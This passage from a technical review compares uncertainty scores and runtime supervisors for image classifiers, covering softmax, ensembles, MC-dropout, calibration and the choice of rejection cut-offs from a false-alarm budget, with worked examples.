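The distance performs best only when the images belong to none of the classes the network knows. The results are similar on Jaeger and colleagues' main measure, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all cut-offs. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the new images were very different from the training data, and mostly lost their advantage when the new classes were similar to the old ones.

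Rounding may explain some of the results in other papers where softmax did worse than competing methods. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high softmax scores to exactly 1, so they could no longer be ranked against each other. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of one vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested only the kinds of image the models were built for. They compared nine confidence scores on six collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of retinas. Again, none consistently beat the softmax baseline. Ensembles of three networks were more accurate than single networks (68.2% compared with 66.3% on kidney cells, for example), but they were not consistently better at ranking the mistakes that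 remained.

TrustScore, one of the nine, compares an input's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of another class. It worked well on some datasets but poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's activations separated the classes less cleanly.

Softmax did best in these comparisons, but it was not good enough to rely on alone. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every collection, which is clearly better than guessing. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the cut-off to allow false alarms on 20% of correct predictions, softmax still missed a very high share of the errors on most collections.

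### Why the studies can all be right

Weiss and colleagues measured whether a supervisor separates difficult inputs from ordinary ones, whereas Jaeger, Bernhardt and their colleagues measured whether it separates wrong predictions from right ones. A supervisor can score very differently on the two measures, because models often label difficult inputs correctly.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 ordinary images wrong and 200 of 1,000 corrupted images wrong. A supervisor that flags every corrupted image and no ordinary ones has an AUROC of 1.00 for separating corrupted images from ordinary ones. If the system rejects every flagged image, it catches 200 of the 250 errors but also rejects 800 correct predictions. The supervisor's AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones is only 0.67.

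Real classifiers can be more robust than this hypothetical one. Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformer labelled 93% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a perfect corruption detector would have rejected mostly correct predictions.

Every prediction on an invalid image or a new class is wrong, so the two measures largely coincide on these inputs. Jaeger and colleagues made them coincide completely in their new-class tests by leaving out wrong predictions on ordinary images. Activation distances did best in these tests, as they had in the study by Weiss and colleagues. The studies therefore seem to contradict each other mostly because they differed in how many test inputs had a right answer that the model could give.

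### What newer benchmarks have changed

Networks have improved since 2022, and so have dedicated supervisors. For inputs that have a right answer, softmax still leads almost everywhere.

Shin and Kim compared 20 supervisors on five networks trained on ImageNet, a 1,000-class photograph collection. They tested the supervisors on images corrupted in 75 combinations of type and strength, photographs that tend to fool classifiers, and artistic renditions. On ViT-B/16, the largest softmax value separated wrong from right predictions with an average AUROC of 0.854. TrustScore was the best supervisor based only on activation distances, at 0.826, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423, worse than guessing. On ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.807, against 0.853 for softmax. A distance that works fairly well on one network can fail on another, so builders should test it on the model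 they plan to use before relying on it.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found the same order on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where softmax scored 0.923 and an activation distance scored 0.822. This small test used one network, trained once, but its result agrees with those of the larger tests.

Kalita and Singh offer a mathematical reason why another kind of additional check adds little on clean images. Their consistency check applies six mild changes to an image and looks at whether the label and the confidence stay the same. Let *γ* be the margin between the two largest logits, the numbers from which the softmax layer computes its output, and let *Δ* be the change in all the logits when the image changes. They prove that the label can flip only if:

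***γ* ≤ √2 × ‖*Δ*‖**

where ‖*Δ*‖ is the length of *Δ*. A label is therefore fragile when its margin is small or the change in the logits is large. The softmax score already reflects the margin, so the check can contribute only through the size of the change. Among clean images with similar margins, that size predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. For the convolutional networks they tested, the full check scored 0.057 below softmax on average and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

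Nearly all the error-detection tests in these benchmarks used images from classes the models knew, so the results do not overturn the case for dedicated supervisors on invalid inputs. Medical images may also be harder than the 2022 results suggest when scanners or patients differ from those in training. Kalita and Singh cite a large 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues that studied this situation and found that no score was best in every setting.

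### Combining supervisors

Because different supervisors miss different errors, Weiss and colleagues conclude that a system facing all four kinds of difficult input needs several diverse supervisors. A developer can combine their scores into one or give each supervisor its own cut-off.

Combining signals can make error detection worse. When Gogulapati combined the softmax score, entropy and activation distance by logistic regression, the AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.881. The regression had only 76 wrong predictions to learn from, and it was trained to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank the predictions.

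Shin and Kim had more success by first removing what the two scores have in common. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all the training data improved the distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used it alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax. Most of the information about classes was already in the softmax number. Their method, CANARY, therefore discards the 512 directions in which the activations of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures how far the input lies from training images of the predicted class. It then converts both scores to percentiles and combines them:

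**combined confidence = *w* × ln(*s*₁) + (1 − *w*) × ln(*s*₂)**

Here *s*₁ is the softmax percentile, *s*₂ is the distance percentile, and the builder chooses the weight *w* on a validation set. The best weights were between 0.70 and 0.95, so softmax always counted for more than distance. CANARY's AUROC matched or beat softmax's in 379 of 385 tests and was never more than 0.0002 lower. Its average gains were also small, at 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4, where softmax was weakest. The method is a reasonable refinement because it adds only about 50 microseconds per image, but it can't detect an unfamiliar input whose activations look typical of the wrong class.

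Separate cut-offs suit supervisors that look for different problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) arranges three supervisors in series for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is on a normal approach. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training data. The model runs only after these two checks, and the third supervisor then checks its internal values for signs of an error.

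A system that accepts a prediction only when every supervisor accepts it will miss no more errors than any one of them would alone, but it will also have all their false alarms. Two supervisors that each reject 5% of correct predictions will together reject up to 10%, so the second has to catch enough additional errors to justify the extra false alarms.

Separate scores can also guide the choice of fallback. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes a robot monitor that uses both the reconstruction error of its forecasts and the variance between MC-dropout passes. A cut-off for each sorts situations into four groups, by whether the situation is familiar and whether the model is confident. An uncertainty score alone would accept unfamiliar situations in which the model is confident.

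Li and colleagues are sceptical of hybrids that combine softmax scores with activation distances, because both measures come from a network that never had to learn what unfamiliar inputs look like. Their objection applies less to the runway system's first two checks, which use other sensors and the image itself. If the main worry is inputs the model was never meant to receive, a second supervisor that draws on such sources is the safer choice.

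The table below gives a starting point for each kind of error, to be tested on the system's own data. If several kinds are likely, the system needs a supervisor for each.

| Expected error | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on familiar kinds of input | Own uncertainty | No dedicated supervisor consistently beats softmax |
| Ambiguous inputs | Own uncertainty | Softmax scores spread over the competing classes; activation distances miss them |
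| Corrupted inputs that still have a right label | Own uncertainty; both if softmax ranks errors poorly on validation data | Detecting the corruption itself causes many false alarms |
| A poorly trained model in ordinary conditions | Own uncertainty, from an ensemble | In simulated driving, an autoencoder missed many such failures because the road looked normal |
| Objects from classes the model does not know | Both | Activation distances often lead, but feature collapse can defeat either |
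| Inputs of the wrong kind altogether | Dedicated supervisor | MDSA did well in both directions; an autoencoder only when the invalid inputs were more complex than the training data |
| Deliberate attacks | Both, with the dedicated supervisor able to reject on its own | A strong attack makes the softmax score look safe, and an attacker may target the second supervisor too |

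## Computing an uncertainty score

A model's uncertainty score can come from one pass through the network or from many. A single pass gives a classifier's softmax probabilities, which the builder has to reduce to one score. Repeated passes also show how much the prediction changes when some neurons are turned off or when training starts from different random weights.

### Scores from a single pass

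Let *p(c)* be the softmax number for class *c*, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the largest and second largest of these numbers. Weiss and Tonella describe three scores that need nothing else:

- **Largest softmax number:** *p*₁, a measure of confidence. The uncertainty score is 1 − *p*₁.
- **Gap between the top two classes:** *p*₁ − *p*₂, also a measure of confidence. It is small when two classes compete closely.
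- **Entropy:** *H(p)* = −Σ *p(c)* × ln *p(c)*, summed over all classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share.

For the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the largest probability is 0.70 and the gap between the two largest is 0.50. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of classes so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives 0.73 here. The division doesn't change how predictions rank, because the number of classes is the same for every input.

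With two classes, all three scores put predictions in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. The output (0.6, 0.4, 0) has a smaller largest number than the first output and a gap of only 0.20, so it is less certain by both measures. But it is more certain by entropy, which is only 0.67 nats because the third class gets 0. If softmax numbers were true probabilities, the chance of a wrong prediction would be 1 − *p*₁, which is 30% for the first output and 40% for (0.6, 0.4, 0), so entropy would put the two in the wrong order.

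Softmax numbers are not true probabilities, and only tests can show whether this matters. It seems to matter little. Jaeger and colleagues' main measure was the average error rate among accepted predictions. On CIFAR-100, a convolutional network had a rate of 7.0% using the largest softmax number and 7.7% using entropy, while a vision transformer had a rate of 1.4% with either.

They also tried the largest logit, taken before the softmax layer. Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between logits, so (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) give the same result. This discards the overall size of the logits, which may help reveal unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100, using the largest logit raised the convolutional network's average error rate on ordinary images from 7.0% to 8.8%, but lowered it from 32% to 27% when the test included new classes from TinyImageNet. The largest logit is worth trying if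 new classes are the main concern.

### Repeated passes through the model

Many networks contain dropout layers, which set each neuron's output to 0 with a fixed probability during training. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few neurons. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. MC-dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses what Rabanser describes as a random sub-network of the full model.

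MC-dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has probability distributions for its weights, as Flipout does. Critics have objected that MC-dropout does not capture every kind of uncertainty.

There is no reason to raise the dropout rate for the sake of the score, even though the passes would vary more. Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each of nine rates, from 0.1 to 0.9, on three image collections. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked well on all three. On MNIST the rate made little difference up to 0.7, while on CIFAR-10 the scores gradually worsened from about 0.4.

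The members of a deep ensemble differ because they start from different weights, and training them all takes longer than training one network. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on ImageNet took about 3 hours of graphics-processor time for a single network and about 25 hours for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a single network took half an hour and an ensemble took 5 hours.

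### Combining the outputs

Suppose the system makes *N* passes, and let *pₙ(c)* be the softmax number for class *c* in pass *n*. The average output is:

***p̄(c)* = (1/*N*) × Σ *pₙ(c)***

where the sum runs over the passes. Let *ĉ* be the class with the largest average, which becomes the prediction, and let *v* be the number of passes whose own top class is *ĉ*. Four scores are in common use. The table also gives their values for two hypothetical ensembles of five networks that choose between two classes. In the first, every network outputs (0.6, 0.4). In the second, three networks output (1, 0) and two output (0, 1).

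| Score | Formula | All five output (0.6, 0.4) | Three output (1, 0), two (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean softmax, as uncertainty | 1 − *p̄(ĉ)* | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Variation ratio | 1 − *v*/*N* | 0 | 0.40 |
| Predictive entropy | *H(p̄)* | 0.67 nats | 0.67 nats |
| Mutual information | *H(p̄)* − (1/*N*) × Σ *H(pₙ)* | 0 | 0.67 nats |

The average output is (0.6, 0.4) in both cases, so mean softmax gives both ensembles the same score, and so does predictive entropy. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual outputs, so it measures only the uncertainty that comes from disagreement. In the first ensemble, every network is equally undecided, as expected for an ambiguous input. In the second, each network is certain but they contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the input.

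That difference can help to choose a fallback, but it is a poor basis for the acceptance rule. If the averages are right, both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong, yet a supervisor that used mutual information would accept the first. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) explains that the largest softmax number was better than mutual information at rejecting errors on CIFAR-100 because mistakes on ordinary images come from both ambiguity and gaps in training, and mutual information reflects only the gaps.

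An older result fits the same explanation. Geifman and El-Yaniv used MC-dropout to measure how much the top class's softmax score varied between passes, which again measures only disagreement. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this variance did as well as a single softmax score. On ImageNet, with 60% of predictions accepted, the error rate was over 20% using the variance and 10% using the softmax score.

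Mutual information also doesn't reliably pick out unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues expected it to do best on new classes, and the average entropy of the individual passes to do best on ordinary images. The average entropy was generally better on ordinary images, but mutual information had no consistent advantage on new classes. In the comparison of 16 supervisors, mutual information had helped classifiers of fashion images recognize digits as invalid, so its value seems to depend on the model and the kind of input.

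### Models that predict a number

For a network that predicts a steering angle or a price, the score can come from the spread of repeated passes. If pass *n* gives the value *yₙ* and the average is *ȳ*, the system uses *ȳ* as its prediction and the variance as its uncertainty score:

***s*² = Σ (*yₙ* − *ȳ*)² / (*N* − 1)**

Suppose five passes give steering angles of 2, 3, 2, 4 and 4 degrees. The average is 3 degrees and the variance is 1. If they give −8, −9, 9, 8 and 10 degrees instead, the average is 2 degrees, which is close to the first. But every pass is far from that average, so the variance is 92.5. This could happen when the car can pass an obstacle on either side and the average would steer it into the obstacle.

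The variance is low when all the passes agree, even if the quantity is hard to predict. Weiss and Tonella describe an alternative for ensembles, in which each network has a second output that estimates the variance of its own prediction, and the system averages these estimates. During training, each network learns where the data are noisy. The builder can add the average to *s*² to cover both noise and disagreement, but has to change each network's design and training to get the second output.

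### Ranking and calibration

Applying any strictly increasing function *g* to both the uncertainty scores and the cut-off leaves every decision unchanged, because *u(i)* < *t* exactly when *g*(*u(i)*) < *g*(*t*). The builder can therefore reach the same combinations of acceptance rate and supervised accuracy with either the old score or the new one. For instance, variance is the square of standard deviation, so the two are interchangeable as uncertainty scores.

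A score is *calibrated* if its values are true probabilities. For a confidence score *s*, this means that for every value *v*:

**P(prediction is correct | *s* = *v*) = *v***

Calibration and ranking are separate properties. A classifier with 90% accuracy that assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its score to decide which predictions to accept. A classifier that assigns 0.99 to every right prediction and 0.98 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two values perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones.

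Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare how an uncertainty score ranks predictions with a perfect ranking, in which every correct prediction is accepted before any wrong one. With accuracy *a* and acceptance rate *b*, the best possible supervised accuracy is 1 if *b* is at most *a*, and *a*/*b* otherwise. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and its supervisor accepts 961 predictions. A perfect ranking would give a supervised accuracy of 950/961, or 98.9%. If 30 of the accepted predictions are wrong, the actual supervised accuracy is 96.9%, so a better score could raise it by at most two percentage points. The full gain may not be achievable, because some inputs are too ambiguous for any score to predict which answers are wrong.

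The most common way to calibrate a classifier is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by the same number *T* before the softmax layer:

***p(c)* = exp(*z(c)*/*T*) / Σ exp(*z(j)*/*T*)**

where *z(c)* is the logit for class *c* and the sum runs over all classes *j*. The builder picks the *T* that makes the softmax numbers fit a validation set best. The predicted class stays the same, and with two classes so does the order of the predictions.

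With three or more classes, however, changing the temperature can change the order. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At *T* = 1 their largest softmax values are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first prediction is more certain. At *T* = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second is more certain. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with logits well below the largest, and the first input has two of these while the second has one.

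Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare. In their tests of three network designs on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the distance to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance most. Temperature scaling may affect the ranking more when there are many classes. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, supervised accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over all acceptance rates, was 92.7% for the plain network and 91.4% with temperature scaling. Because scaling does not change the predicted classes, the drop probably comes from reordering the predictions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, temperature scaling raised the average from 99.3% to 99.4%.

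A builder needs calibrated probabilities when the uncertainty score is used for more than accepting predictions. For example, a patient may use it to decide about further tests, or a system may use it to weigh the expected harm of an error against the drawbacks of its fallback. A cut-off of 0.05 also means a 5% risk only if the score is calibrated. In these cases, the builder can keep the original score for accepting predictions and calculate a calibrated one separately.

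### Ties between scores

A ranking loses information when many predictions have the same score, because the supervisor must then accept or reject all of them together. Some calibration methods create such ties by design. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores within a range with a single value, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide which predictions to accept.

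Rounding can also create ties. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.00000006 away from it. If the softmax values of all the other classes add up to less than half of that gap, the computer rounds the largest value to exactly 1. This happens most in accurate, confident networks. Jaeger and colleagues also tested 16-bit numbers on the CIFAR-10 vision transformer that did better with 64-bit arithmetic, and counted the predictions whose largest softmax value was rounded to 1. AUROC here measures how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones.

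| Precision | Predictions rounded to exactly 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 0.69 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 0.86 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 0.95 |

Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space. They recommend converting logits to 64 bits before the softmax, or applying temperature scaling first. A builder can also add up the softmax values of the other classes instead of subtracting the largest from 1, since computers store numbers near 0 much more precisely than numbers near 1. Rabanser and Papernot mention adding tiny random noise to break ties, which lets the builder reach a chosen acceptance rate but cannot recover the original order of the tied predictions.

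### Which score to choose

Weiss and Tonella compared the scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of European traffic signs, with ordinary and corrupted images and three cut-offs for each. They judged each combination by the harmonic mean of supervised accuracy *A* and acceptance rate *b*:

***S*₁ = 2 × *A* × *b* / (*A* + *b*)**

The table gives the average ranks of 11 of the 15 combinations of model and score, where 1 is best and 15 is worst. It leaves out the four with Flipout, which came last.

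| Model | Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Largest softmax number | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Single pass | Gap between top two | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Single pass | Entropy | 5.7 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| MC-dropout | Mean softmax | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| MC-dropout | Variation ratio | 6.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| MC-dropout | Predictive entropy | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
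| MC-dropout | Mutual information | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble | Mean softmax | 9.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble | Variation ratio | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Ensemble | Predictive entropy | 9.8 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Ensemble | Mutual information | 11.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

No score was best in every case, but ensembles did best overall, and Weiss and Tonella recommend them to developers with enough computing power. Plain softmax scores did about as well as MC-dropout, including on eight pretrained ImageNet networks. Among the seven scores compared on those networks, the largest softmax value had an average rank of 3.6, and mean softmax with MC-dropout had an average rank of 3.3.

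The ensembles' overall lead depends entirely on the variation ratio, and that result should be interpreted with some caution. With *N* passes, the variation ratio can take at most *N* different values. Five networks that choose between two classes can only produce 0, 0.2 or 0.4. If all five agree on 85% of inputs, no cut-off can accept exactly 80%, because all the unanimous predictions have the same score.

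This coarseness probably helped the variation ratio in the ranking. Weiss and Tonella set each cut-off to allow false alarms on a fixed share of correct predictions, such as 10%. At that setting, on ordinary MNIST images, the ensemble with the variation ratio accepted 95% of predictions with a supervised accuracy of 98%, which implies false alarms on only about 4% of correct predictions. With the other three scores, the same ensemble accepted 88%, with an accuracy of 99% to 100%. The variation ratio got a better *S*₁ because it accepted more predictions, even though it missed the false-alarm target and let more errors through. On CIFAR-10, where it accepted as many predictions as mean softmax, it ranked slightly lower.

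For the three scores other than the variation ratio, about 20 passes gave nearly the same supervised accuracy as the largest numbers tested, 50 networks for ensembles and 100 passes for MC-dropout. The variation ratio may need considerably more passes to meet a target precisely, so Weiss and Tonella suggest it only to builders who can run many passes, and one of the other three scores to everyone else.

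Hofman and colleagues benchmarked 23 methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. In the table, supervised accuracy is averaged over all acceptance rates. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. In the first of these, the unfamiliar images are new classes that resemble the known ones, and in the second they are textures and wildlife photographs that differ more.

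| Method | Average supervised accuracy | Similar new classes | Very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.7% | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| MC-dropout | 92.1% | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5% | 0.783 | 0.820 |

MC-dropout again brought no clear benefit. The ensemble gained 0.8 percentage points but took about eight times the training time and ten passes per prediction, so it makes most sense where errors have serious consequences or very unfamiliar images are likely. Two variants that need less computation, whose members share most of their weights, did worse than the single network, at 91.2% and 90.2%. All the networks started from published ImageNet weights. If they were trained from scratch, the ensemble's members might differ more from one another and its gain might be larger.

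Before training an ensemble, a builder can use a test described by Rabanser and Papernot to check whether a better score is possible. They trained a small network to predict, from the classifier's internal activations, whether each prediction was wrong, using images that the classifier had not seen in training. If the small network estimates errors better than the softmax score does, the activations contain useful information that the softmax score misses. On CIFAR-10 the network had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, it improved considerably on the softmax score but not on an ensemble's score. Rabanser and Papernot compared squared errors, which also penalize poor calibration, so a builder who only needs a good ranking should compare the network and the softmax score by AUROC.

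## Setting the cut-off from a false-alarm budget

After choosing an uncertainty score, a builder still needs to set the cut-off *t*. One way is to start from a false-alarm budget, the largest share of correct predictions the builder is willing to send to the fallback. Weiss and Tonella call this share *ε* and use the validation set to choose a *t* that should keep the false-alarm rate near *ε* in use, as long as conditions stay similar.

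### From a budget to a value of *t*

The builder runs the model on the validation set, sets the wrong predictions aside and sorts the uncertainty scores of the *n* correct ones from highest to lowest. The budget allows *k* false alarms, where *k* is *ε* × *n* rounded down. Then:

***t* = the *k*-th highest score among the correct predictions**

The supervisor rejects every prediction that scores *t* or more. It therefore rejects exactly *k* of the correct ones, unless several of those share the score *t*. In that case the builder can raise *t* just above the tied value, which keeps false alarms within the budget but leaves part of it unused. If *ε* × *n* is less than 1, the validation set is too small for that budget.

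Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 validation images, getting 900 right and 100 wrong. A budget of 5% allows 45 false alarms, so *t* is the 45th highest score among the 900 right predictions. The supervisor then accepts 855 right predictions. Suppose it also accepts 25 wrong ones. The table compares this middle cut-off with a looser and a stricter one.

| Cut-off | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | False-alarm rate | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted predictions |
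|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 890 | 60 | 1.1% | 95.0% | 6.3% |
| Middle | 855 | 25 | 5.0% | 88.0% | 2.8% |
| Strict | 720 | 5 | 20.0% | 72.5% | 0.7% |
| No supervisor | 900 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Each rate has a different denominator. For the middle cut-off, the false-alarm rate is 45 out of the 900 right predictions, the acceptance rate is 880 out of all 1,000 images, and the error rate is 25 out of the 880 accepted predictions. The builder directly controls only the false-alarm rate, and the other two depend on how well the score separates right predictions from wrong ones.

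The builder therefore can't tell from the budget alone how many images will go to the fallback. The middle cut-off has a budget of 5% but rejects 12% of the images, because it also catches 75 errors. If the fallback is a doctor who has time for only 50 images in every 1,000, the builder can sort the scores of all 1,000 images the same way and take the 50th highest as *t*. This doesn't require labels, but it fixes the acceptance rate instead of the false-alarm rate.

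The right budget depends on how often people will tolerate a needless fallback. A driver whose car correctly reads 200 signs a day would get about ten false alarms with a 5% budget and two with a 1% budget. Weiss and Tonella (2023) suggest making the cut-off adjustable after release, since users differ in how much risk they accept.

### Why the errors in the validation set do not decide

The procedure sets aside the 100 wrong predictions, although they are the ones the supervisor exists to catch. An obvious alternative would use both groups and pick the cut-off with the highest F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight, unlike the F3 score in the driving study:

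**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

The middle cut-off rejects 120 predictions, including 75 of the 100 wrong ones. Its recall is therefore 0.75, its precision is 75/120, or 0.63, and its F1 is 0.68. The loose cut-off has an F1 of 0.53 and the strict one 0.51, so a builder who maximized F1 would choose the middle one.

Weiss and Tonella reject this method because nobody knows in advance which errors the model will make in use. The builder may have no examples of the conditions that cause them, and any available examples may not represent the rest. Weiss and Tonella therefore set *t* from the false alarms in the validation set alone.

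In the example, much can depend on how many errors the model makes. Suppose the supervisor catches the same share of errors in use as on the validation set (40%, 75% and 95% for the three cut-offs), but the model makes more or fewer errors.

| Wrong predictions for every 900 right ones | F1, loose | F1, middle | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
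| 900 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The loose cut-off gives the best F1 when errors are rare, and the strict one does when they are common. The false-alarm rates stay at 1.1%, 5% and 20% however common errors are, because they depend only on the correct predictions. New kinds of error could also change which cut-off is best, since the supervisor might catch a smaller share of them.

The correct predictions in the validation set may not represent those in use either, which limits this argument. For example, fog can make the model more uncertain about signs it still reads correctly, so that false alarms exceed the budget. If conditions stay the same, the validation errors are informative, and a builder can count how many of them the chosen cut-off misses. That count may not hold in unfamiliar conditions.

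### Supervised accuracy and the S1 score

A supervisor's F1 also doesn't show how accurate the resulting system is. Weiss and Tonella therefore evaluate the model and the supervisor together, using supervised accuracy *A*, which is the accuracy on accepted predictions only, and acceptance rate *b*. For a model that predicts a number, the mean squared error over accepted predictions can replace accuracy. The builder then has to estimate lower and upper bounds from data to rescale the error to between 0 and 1.

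The S1 score, with which they ranked the uncertainty scores, is the harmonic mean of the two. For the 1,000 images it gives these results:

| Cut-off | Supervised accuracy | Acceptance rate | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 93.7% | 95.0% | 0.94 |
| Middle | 97.2% | 88.0% | 0.92 |
| Strict | 99.3% | 72.5% | 0.84 |
| No supervisor | 90.0% | 100% | 0.95 |

By this measure, the best choice is to have no supervisor. Even a perfect supervisor, which rejected exactly the 100 wrong predictions, would do no better. Its supervised accuracy would be 100% and its acceptance rate 90%, the reverse of the figures without a supervisor, so the harmonic mean would still be 0.95. S1 gives accuracy and acceptance rate equal weight, which makes no sense for a car, where a missed error can do far more harm than a false alarm.

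Weiss and Tonella also define a weighted version:

**S*β* = (1 + *β*²) × *A* × *b* / (*β*² × *A* + *b*)**

A *β* below 1 gives more weight to accuracy. With *β* = 0.5, the middle cut-off scores highest at 0.95, against 0.94 for the loose one and 0.92 for both the strict one and no supervisor. With *β* = 0.1, the strict cut-off scores highest at 0.99. The builder can therefore make any of the cut-offs score highest by choosing *β*, and the formula gives no basis for that choice.

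S1 is more useful for comparing uncertainty scores once the budget is fixed, which is how Weiss and Tonella use it. If two scores have the same false-alarm rate on the same model, the one that catches more errors has higher supervised accuracy. It also has a slightly lower acceptance rate because it rejects more predictions, so both figures are worth checking, not just their mean.

### Results on ordinary test images

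Weiss and Tonella set cut-offs for false-alarm budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% on ordinary validation images, then applied them to test images. The traffic sign images came from several European collections. Many were of poor quality, and some signs had far more examples than others. For ImageNet, they averaged the results of eight pretrained networks. The table gives the results for the largest softmax output from a single pass.

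| Test images | Accuracy without supervisor | 1% budget: supervised accuracy | 1% budget: acceptance rate | 10% budget: supervised accuracy | 10% budget: acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 97% | 98% | nearly 100% | 88% |
| Traffic signs | 79% | 88% | 89% | 96% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 83% | 98% | 89% | 83% |
| ImageNet | 74% | 77% | 95% | 84% | 79% |

With a 10% budget, the simplest score makes a poor sign reader fairly reliable, provided the system can do without about a quarter of its predictions. The share of all signs that the system misreads and accepts falls from 21% to about 3%. Even a 1% budget removes about half of the errors.

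The figures imply that the 10% cut-off caught about 86% of the errors on traffic signs but only about half of those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A cut-off set for a 1% budget caught less than a tenth of the errors on CIFAR-10. Misread signs may be easier to catch because many are blurred or dark, which spreads the softmax numbers over several classes.

With a 10% budget, the supervisor rejects 12 of every 100 digits, although the model gets only about three wrong. So roughly three quarters of the rejected predictions are right, and a person who checks them may soon stop looking carefully. On traffic signs, by contrast, the supervisor rejects 26 of every 100 predictions, and about 18 of those are real errors.

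Selecting the budget by S1 would have meant choosing the smaller one on all four collections. On traffic signs, for example, S1 was 0.89 with a 1% budget and 0.84 with a 10% budget, although the larger budget left less than a third as many errors.

The published figures suggest that the cut-offs kept to their budgets. With a single pass and a 10% budget, the system accepted 74% of the traffic signs and read 96% of these correctly, so 71% of all signs were accepted and read correctly. The model alone read 79% correctly, so the supervisor rejected about a tenth of the correct predictions, as intended. The results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match the budget equally well.

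The ensemble of 50 networks exceeded its false-alarm budget on traffic signs. Its accuracy without a supervisor was 81%. Using the average softmax number, it accepted 68% of inputs with a supervised accuracy of 99%, so it rejected about 17% of its right predictions instead of 10%. Part of the improvement from 96% to 99% came from a stricter cut-off than the budget called for. Perhaps its certainty scores were higher on the validation signs than on the test signs.

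A builder should therefore recount false alarms on labelled images that were not used to set *t*. Even a cut-off that passes this check is valid only for similar inputs. On corrupted digits, the single network's 10% cut-off accepted only 49%.

### Fitting a curve to ordinary scores

Sorting the scores works only if the validation set contains enough examples near the cut-off. With a budget of 0.01%, the set needs at least 10,000 correct predictions to allow a single false alarm. Stocco and colleagues, who built the driving supervisor SelfOracle, avoided this requirement by fitting a curve to the scores and reading the cut-off from it.

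SelfOracle's score is the average squared difference between the pixels of an image and those of the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the average of their squares roughly follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that covers only positive numbers. Stocco and colleagues found the curve that best fits the scores from ordinary driving and set:

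***t* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *ε*)**

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *x*, so a share *ε* lies to the right of *t*. In their example, the curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives an average score of 0.038. A budget of 5% puts *t* at about 0.056, and 1% puts it at about 0.065.

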